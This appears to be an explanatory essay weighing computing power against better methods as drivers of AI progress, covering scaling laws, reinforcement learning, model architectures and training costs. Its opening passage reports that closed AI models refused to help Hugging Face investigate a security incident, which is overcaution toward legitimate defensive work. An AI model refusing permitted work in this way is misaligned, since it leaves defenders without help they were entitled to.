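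Fortune (2026) reported that the closed models that refused to help Hugging Face investigate were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. Even so, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and recommends that defenders have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Mishcon de Reya would prefer closed providers to loosen restrictions for professionals in return for real accountability.

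### Who decides who gets access

Under that arrangement, somebody has to choose the professionals. Anthropic already does this with Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models. The US government also did it after its June order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the newsletter Zero In, the government first let a limited group of American infrastructure organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls for everyone else three days later.

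Anthropic had called the order disproportionate and said that other companies' models offered similar abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* points out that this is close to the argument for open weights, which is that restricting one model takes it away from people who follow the rules while the capability remains available elsewhere. In Anthropic's defence, the article adds that the company wanted to keep selling access to a model it could still withdraw, which is different from giving everyone a permanent copy.

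Seger and her co-authors had already warned in 2023 that companies would favour outside researchers who suited their market interests, and suggested that an independent body decide who gets access. Sanfilippo wants an international safety organisation because he does not think a few chief executives have the legitimacy to make such choices. Anthropic's framework lists ways to restrain the government, such as requiring the agency to go to court and to hold equally capable models to the same standard, but none would help a security researcher whom Anthropic turned away.

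### Acting before or after the first disaster

Mishcon de Reya argues that closed weights provide only temporary protection, because models leak, open alternatives improve and governments get what they want anyway. Alexander estimates the gap between the best closed and open models at about six months. He expects open weights to become unsustainable eventually, but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He argues that governments rarely act before a disaster but react strongly after a small one. He predicts that criminals will use open models for hacking and cause billions of dollars in damage, and that restrictions will follow long before society collapses.

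Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. He argues that most bioterrorists are incompetent and that AI will make their attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack should come first and prompt governments to act. He acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack before a far deadlier one. His plan also can't reverse a release that has already happened. A ban passed after the first attack could stop the next release, but people who had already downloaded the model used in that attack would still have it.

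## The case that computing power drives progress

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computing keeps getting cheaper. During a single project, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what experts know about the problem. Some years later, computers are far more powerful, and a method that can use the extra power overtakes the one built on expert knowledge.

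In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems that engineers had filled with knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features people had thought important.

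Sutton still thinks methods matter, and he advises choosing ones that keep improving as they get more computation. He recommends two, search and learning. By contrast, a chess program that follows a fixed list of expert rules would not improve even with a thousand times more chips. Even modern vision networks keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image.

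The essay is also about computation getting cheaper for everyone, not about one company buying more of it than its competitors. The Dwarkesh Podcast's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* presents Sutton as believing that larger language models are a dead end. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, takes his argument to be that such models cannot learn on the job, so they will need a new architecture however large they get.

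### Scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how much better a language model predicts the next token in a text as computation increases. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how this is measured with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average error over a large amount of text, and lower is better.

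Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law when model size, data or compute grows. For compute, the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times more compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, notes that a power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Developers can extend that line to forecast a larger model's loss before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues found that the network's shape mattered much less. Changing its ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was a co-author of the 2020 paper.

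Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and proposed this formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can be sure which word comes after "I really like". The second term is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra error from training on a limited amount of data. The researchers chose A, B and the exponents *a* and *b* to fit their results. (E and A here are unrelated to the E and A in the formula for effective compute.)

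The coefficients they published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the errors worse. The published version implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for their own model and their other two methods supported that choice. The corrected formula gives about 20:

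L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/D⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

### What ten times more compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues called their own model Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The corrected formula gives:

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974

To use ten times more compute, multiply both the parameters and the tokens by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The first term stays the same and the other two shrink:

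L = 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 ≈ 1.921

The table continues the calculation for two more tenfold increases.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.023 |

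The first tenfold increase lowers the total loss by 2.7%, but it removes a third of the loss that training can reduce. The probability the model typically gives the correct token (the geometric average) rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2%.

Each further tenfold increase in compute removes about another third of the remaining reducible error, so halving that error takes roughly 50 times the compute. A developer that wants to remove a third every two years has to multiply its compute by ten every two years. Cheaper chips provide some of that increase, but the rest has to come from larger budgets. The lower rows of the table are extrapolations, since the largest models in the experiments had only a little over 16 billion parameters.

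### Bigger models or more data

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much data. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

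For a tenfold increase in compute, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both model size and training data by about 3.2 times. Chinchilla had the same compute budget as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It was also cheaper to run. According to the corrected formula, a training run with a good balance of model size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. The research that measured the value of compute therefore also found a way to use less of it.

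Part of the earlier mistake came from how Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. They used the same schedule for every run, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews later work that found further causes, including how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, and confirms the 2022 advice.

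That advice only covers how to get the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers now train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. A company with hundreds of millions of users can recover the extra training cost quickly.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The compute argument now covers reinforcement learning and the use of finished models, as well as pre-training, the first pass over broad data. In reinforcement learning, more compute allows more attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A reasoning model then uses additional compute when it answers a customer.

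Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. For a model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3, a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 100 times as many operations, and it has to repeat that work for the next question. Both uses of compute fit Sutton's essay fairly well, since reinforcement learning is a form of learning and trying out several lines of reasoning is a form of search.

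Before GPT-5, each new whole-number version of GPT used about 100 times more training compute than the last. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, though it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

The research group's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

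OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 or something larger, but that would have required more experiments, more post-training data and more time. Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI pushed post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

Post-training could not stay cheap for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and further increases would be expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

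The comparison also leaves out experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research computing, including final training runs, would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final training run but more in its development overall. Someone who believes that compute drives progress can reasonably count all of this compute, but doing so makes the claim much harder for outsiders to check.

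### Better prediction and useful ability

Scaling laws forecast how well a model predicts text, but people want models that can repair software or prove theorems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that the two abilities are closely connected. He thinks most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. He published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

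A small fall in average loss can matter a great deal. Even a weak model predicts many tokens correctly, such as the closing bracket in a line of code. If the remaining improvement comes mostly from hard tokens, such as the next step in a proof, a model may become much more useful while its average loss barely falls.

But models with the same loss can also differ widely in ability. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss helps forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's comparison, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the company's capability index. GPT-4.5 has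 a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

Open-weight models show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Newer models still scored higher on another capability index, improving 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

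Reinforcement learning and long answers also use compute, so none of this refutes the broader compute argument, but it does make the argument less precise. A developer can use the 2022 formula to estimate how much another billion dollars would reduce loss, but not how much better the finished product would be.

### Limits on data, power and money

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. If the compute for a training run grew 2.5 times a year, a tenfold increase would take two and a half years. The capacity of the largest data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's site in Atlanta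 could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month.

Data could run short before computing power does. By the corrected formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens could not have got its loss below 1.892. With enough data, a model trained with about 100 times Chinchilla's compute could. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be usable by 2030, counting images, video and repeated use. It estimated that this was enough for a training run of at least 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, while chip production would allow between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

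Those estimates consider only the quantity of data, but better selection can make the same amount of data more useful. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in small experiments that data improvements between 2019 and 2025 were equivalent to using 12 times more compute, while model improvements were equivalent to using 3.7 times more. Reinforcement learning needs its own data, such as suitable tasks and practice environments, which developers have to build.

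Electricity supply has not stopped the growth in computing power so far. In January 2026, the world's AI chips together had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described AI as drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use.

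Money looks like the nearer limit. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies can keep spending more than they earn by borrowing or selling shares, but only while investors expect the returns to justify it. Compute for answering users is easier to finance than training, because customers pay for it as they use it. Companies pay for training in the hope of future sales, and under a power law each new model has to cost several times more to train than the last.

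### Did pre-training stop working?

From late 2024, news reports suggested that larger pre-training runs were no longer producing worthwhile gains. GPT-4.5's release in early 2025 seemed to confirm this. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered its big new model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. When GPT-5 then used less compute, the headlines declaring that scaling was over seemed right.

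*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tested the effect of compute using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta's methods probably changed little in that time, so differences in performance should mostly reflect compute. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, matched or beat the performance predicted by extending the trend. Larger pre-training runs still improved models as expected, but developers had found cheaper ways to improve them.

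OpenAI's loss figures also show that the slowdown in pretraining was real but temporary. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Progress in overall ability did not slow during the earlier period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, with the change coming at about the time reasoning models appeared.

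The faster fall in loss does not by itself show that compute caused it. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI solved its pre-training problems in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used chips it had previously been unable to use well. If so, methods and compute were both responsible. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks that more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

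Anthropic's progress is harder to explain by compute alone. Sam McCandlish, another lead author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast implies that GPT-4, a model from 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so these models used less than five times as much. McCandlish's figure is for single training runs and excludes the experiments before them. OpenAI's chart shows dates but not training compute, and Raschka would like to see the same curve plotted against FLOP.

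## The case that better methods drive progress

If Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with training runs less than five times the size of GPT-4's, larger runs alone cannot explain the improvement. Some people who credit better methods make the weak claim that such methods get more out of the same compute. Others make the strong claim that no amount of compute will be enough unless someone also replaces the present methods.

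The disagreement is over the strong claim, because the weak one is hard to dispute. GPT-3 and OpenAI's much newer gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute, but Epoch AI points out that the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Rich Sutton could accept the weak claim too, since he advises researchers to choose their methods carefully.

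### Why more compute may not be enough

Ilya Sutskever's doubts about scaling drew attention because he had been OpenAI's chief scientist when the company scaled up to GPT-3. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers." He said companies had liked scaling as a low-risk investment because they knew that using the same methods with more data and computing power would produce a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and he did not believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything.

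Sutskever's main complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. Developers also choose training tasks with public benchmarks in mind, which would explain why a model can score very well on them but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

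Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, but not in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning, and that researchers could find it. He says he has ideas about how but can't discuss them freely, so outsiders can't assess that part of his argument.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to replace language models. According to Jo's *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that the next breakthrough would not come from ever-larger language models. His favourite example is that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. His explanation, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*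 (2026), is that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict.

LeCun's alternative is a "world model", which learns how the physical world behaves and predicts the results of actions. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports that his design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A system of this kind turns camera images from now and a moment later into two compact descriptions, and learns to predict the later description from the earlier one. When a glass falls off a table, the system has to predict that the glass will break, but not where every splinter will land.

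In her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker, formerly a research leader at the AI company Cohere, points to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, for example, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. She credits techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions, distillation and letting a model reason step by step. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss after pre-training, and that performance on real tasks often doesn't follow a smooth curve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted, which fits her argument.

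Her comparison of model sizes is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴. Llama has 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute. BLOOM, which was trained on fewer than 400 billion tokens, used less compute than Llama 3 8B. A fivefold reduction is still impressive, and it supports the weak claim.

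All three critics have a financial stake in this argument, and investors in their companies are betting that the large developers are missing something. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has raised $3 billion. LeCun left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for his startup, AMI Labs, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). Hooker raised $50 million for Adaption Labs, which aims to build models that keep learning without expensive retraining.

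### The strong claim in 2026

Some people take the strong claim to mean that progress will stall, but events in 2026 counted against that reading. Pre-training sped up again at OpenAI, and the company's models produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. In February Hooker told Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, that most labs would not quadruple the size of their models each year, mainly because of "saturation in the architecture." Five months later Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, with 2.8 times the parameters of the previous summer's K2. The increase was less than fourfold, but it doesn't look much like saturation.

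After the interview, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported. LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and software development, where models have done best. In other fields, he said, current AI replays knowledge that people have already accumulated, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

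New theorems therefore don't settle the question for either of them. A model can prove a hard theorem after training on an enormous number of problems and still be unable to learn a new trade from a few weeks of practice. A language model that could learn a trade that quickly, or control a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, would be much stronger evidence against their views. Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years.

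The meaning of "present methods" is also unclear, because developers rarely scale up a model without changing anything else. K3 was bigger than K2, but Moonshot had also redesigned the network and changed the data. If every such change counts as a new method, nothing could disprove the strong claim. The claim is testable if "present methods" covers anything that starts from a language model and adds reinforcement learning. So far, results in mathematics and programming have gone against that version of the claim, and it remains an open question in the physical world.

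### Parallel training and partial networks

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, which read a text one word at a time. To process the 500th word, the network needed its result from the 499th. Graphics chips can do thousands of calculations at once, but processing words in sequence left much of that power unused.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, removed that waiting. Each token can use information directly from all the earlier ones, through a mechanism called attention. During training the whole text is already available, so the model can process every position at the same time and learn to predict every next token. It still generates its answers one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The transformer suited graphics chips very well, which makes it an example of what Hooker calls the "hardware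 lottery", where an idea may win because it suits the chips that people happen to have.

A transformer normally uses all its parameters for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3 uses only some of them. For each token, a small component called the router scores the model's specialised blocks, or experts, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters in total but uses only 40 billion for each token. It trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to the company's announcement on Business Wire. With the active parameters, the training compute comes to:

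C ≈ 6 × (4.0 × 10¹⁰) × (2.85 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If every parameter had worked on every token, it would have been:

C ≈ 6 × (7.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.85 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Using all 744 billion of GLM-5's parameters for each token would take almost 19 times as much compute. The true saving is smaller, because a model that did this would probably have been better. GLM-5 has more than twice as many parameters as its predecessor but uses only a quarter more compute per token.

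The method does not save memory, because the router may send the next token to any expert. Running GLM-5 therefore requires keeping all 744 billion parameters loaded. At one byte each, they would fill more than nine 80-gigabyte graphics chips. The LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* adds that mixture-of-experts models use their training data less efficiently, which would matter if good data ran short before chips did.

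### Compressed attention memory

Attention also takes up memory. For every earlier token, a transformer stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The model uses the key to determine whether the earlier token is relevant, and the value holds the information to pass on. Each layer of the network has many attention "heads", which pick out different kinds of information, and in the original design every head has its own keys and values.

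In 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention. The model stores one short list of numbers for each token in each layer, and during training it learns to recover from that list the information that all the attention heads use.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 uses a version of this method. SemiAnalysis lists the model as having 64 heads, with 256 numbers in each key and 256 in each value, and a compressed list of 512 numbers plus 64 that record the token's position. Without compression, one token would take 64 × (256 + 256) = 32,768 numbers in every layer. With compression, it takes 512 + 64 = 576, which is 57 times fewer. At two bytes a number, a text of 100,000 tokens would take about 0.12 gigabytes per layer instead of 6.6, and large models have dozens of layers.

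Other developers had already saved some of this memory by letting several heads share keys and values, so the figure of 57 overstates the gain over ordinary practice. DeepSeek reported a 93% reduction compared with its previous large model, which already used this kind of sharing. A host can use the freed memory to serve more customers on the same chips or to handle longer documents.

GLM-5.2 also uses sparse attention, another DeepSeek method, to reduce the number of earlier tokens that the model has to process, which compression does not do. A quick first pass picks out the most relevant earlier tokens, and the more demanding calculation covers only those. The first pass still has to scan every earlier token, so Z.ai reused each selection in four layers, which cut the operations per token by a factor of 2.9 on texts of a million tokens.

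### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A computer can mark a model's answers in mathematics by comparing the final number with the correct one, and in programming by running the code. DeepSeek used this kind of marking to train R1-Zero, an experimental model published alongside R1, to reason without any human examples of reasoning.

R1-Zero attempts each problem many times during training. Suppose it makes 16 attempts and gets four right. Each right answer scores one and each wrong answer zero, so the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The training program subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. A right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and a wrong one gets about −0.6. The program then adjusts the weights to make the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. R1-Zero's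 accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71% during training.

Comparing attempts with one another also saves computing power by removing the need for a second network. Many earlier systems trained one, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt was going. This estimate is called a value function. Without one, the model learns nothing until it has finished an attempt, which may take thousands of steps. Sutskever expects value functions to return, because a model that notices after 1,000 steps that it has taken a wrong turn could learn from that immediately. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. DeepSeek had found such estimates hard to learn for long chains of reasoning, which Sutskever attributed to a "lack of faith in deep learning."

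In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training had improved models as much as the transformer had, at least on some benchmarks. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can for many benchmark questions, but there is no comparable way to check a business plan or legal advice.

The method also depends on how good the model already is. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek found that a smaller model learned more from training on R1's answers than from its own reinforcement learning, and concluded that going beyond current limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The method gave developers a new reason to buy chips, even though it removed the need for human marking.

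### GLM-5.3 and its unchanged base model

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, is an unusually clean example of progress from better methods because it used the same base model as GLM-5.2, released about eight weeks earlier. Z.ai states in the model card that "every gain comes from post-training." The score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 46.2 to 66.9. Kimi K3, which uses 2.6 times as many active parameters, scored 67.5.

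Those are Z.ai's own measurements, but others also found improvements. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult programming projects, where GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. On a test of professional work run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the score rose from 1508 to 1769, slightly above Claude Fable 5's. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert still suspects that the model is narrower than the best American ones. For instance, it can't process images.

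The main change was in the practice tasks. Z.ai had moved from coding exercises towards "real units of expert work", according to a company post that Constellation Research quotes. But the company also cited "more compute spent training on them", without saying how much more. GLM-5.3 therefore shows that a developer can make large gains without a bigger base model, but not how much of the gain came from better tasks and how much from extra compute.

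### What it costs to find a method

Defenders of the compute view can fairly reply that discovering these methods took many expensive experiments. Sutskever counters that researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, on two graphics chips. No experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he estimates would be about two of today's. If he is right, a company with a modest cluster can test a new idea, and most companies are short of ideas rather than the computing power to test them.

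Patel objected that a small experiment does not show which idea will matter. The transformer became standard because people kept testing it with more and more compute and it kept working. A company with 50 promising ideas would need to do the same to find out which ones keep working at larger scale. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that the big companies divide their compute among many products and projects, so the gap in research compute is smaller than it looks. He conceded that more compute helps build the best system, especially when everyone uses the same approach.

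The transformer supports Patel's objection. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM at different scales. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A researcher who had run only the smaller experiment would have seen a useful improvement but might not have guessed how important it would become. These experiments were tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the advantage keeps growing at the same rate in runs a hundred million times larger.

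If many important methods are scale-dependent in this way, the richest developers benefit most from them, even when someone else invents them. For example, a small company may discover a method as important as the transformer, but a large company can then apply it with far more chips.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

People who credit progress mainly to better methods often cite the cost of DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. V3 uses a mixture of experts and compressed attention, and at its release in December 2024 it competed with leading closed models. DeepSeek put the cost of training it at $5.576 million, which looked strikingly low next to the hundreds of millions that American developers were spending.

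The company got the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

The number of hours is believable because it implies a chip efficiency that good engineers can achieve. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by the hours of pre-training gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, roughly a third of what the Nvidia H800 can do at the usual precision.

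DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and smaller experiments on the network's design, the training methods and the data. It also leaves out salaries, the cost of obtaining data, and running the model for customers. DeepSeek owned its chips, so the rental price is only an accounting assumption. It used 2,048 of them, which would have cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each, not counting servers, networking and a building. The figure also excludes the reinforcement learning that later produced R1, although DeepSeek put that cost at only $294,000.

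The $5.6 million should therefore be compared with the cost of another company's final training run, not with its whole research budget. Even by that comparison, V3 was cheap. A competitor could repeat DeepSeek's run for roughly the same amount if it already had the design, the data, the engineers and somewhere to rent the chips.

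## How much progress came from compute and how much from methods

One cheap training run can't show how overall progress divides between compute and methods, so some researchers compare hundreds of published models, and others train old and new designs side by side. Both groups usually express the benefit of a method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise to bring the same improvement. If a new design reaches a given loss with a third of the compute the old one needs, its gain is three.

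### The eight-month halving time

Most of this work starts from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which drew on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The researchers fitted a formula in which a model's loss depends on its size, its training data and the date, and used the effect of the date to estimate the rate of progress. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty interval of 2 to 22 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year.

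According to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, better methods multiplied effective compute by roughly 22,000 over the whole period, or 4.3 factors of ten, while training compute grew by about seven factors of ten. By this count, methods supplied a little under 40% of the growth in effective compute, and chips and money supplied the rest.

Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, has since criticised it in an article for Epoch AI. The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods on any given date, but some have better methods than others. If those laboratories also have more chips, it is hard to separate the two advantages statistically. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

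### Looking for the 22,000

Gundlach and colleagues tried to list the improvements behind the estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of methods. In experiments called ablations, they took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

The individual gains were small. A newer way of encoding word order gave a gain of a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the rule each unit applies to its input) gave 1.17. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving normalisation (a step that keeps the numbers in a steady range) from after each layer's calculation to before it.

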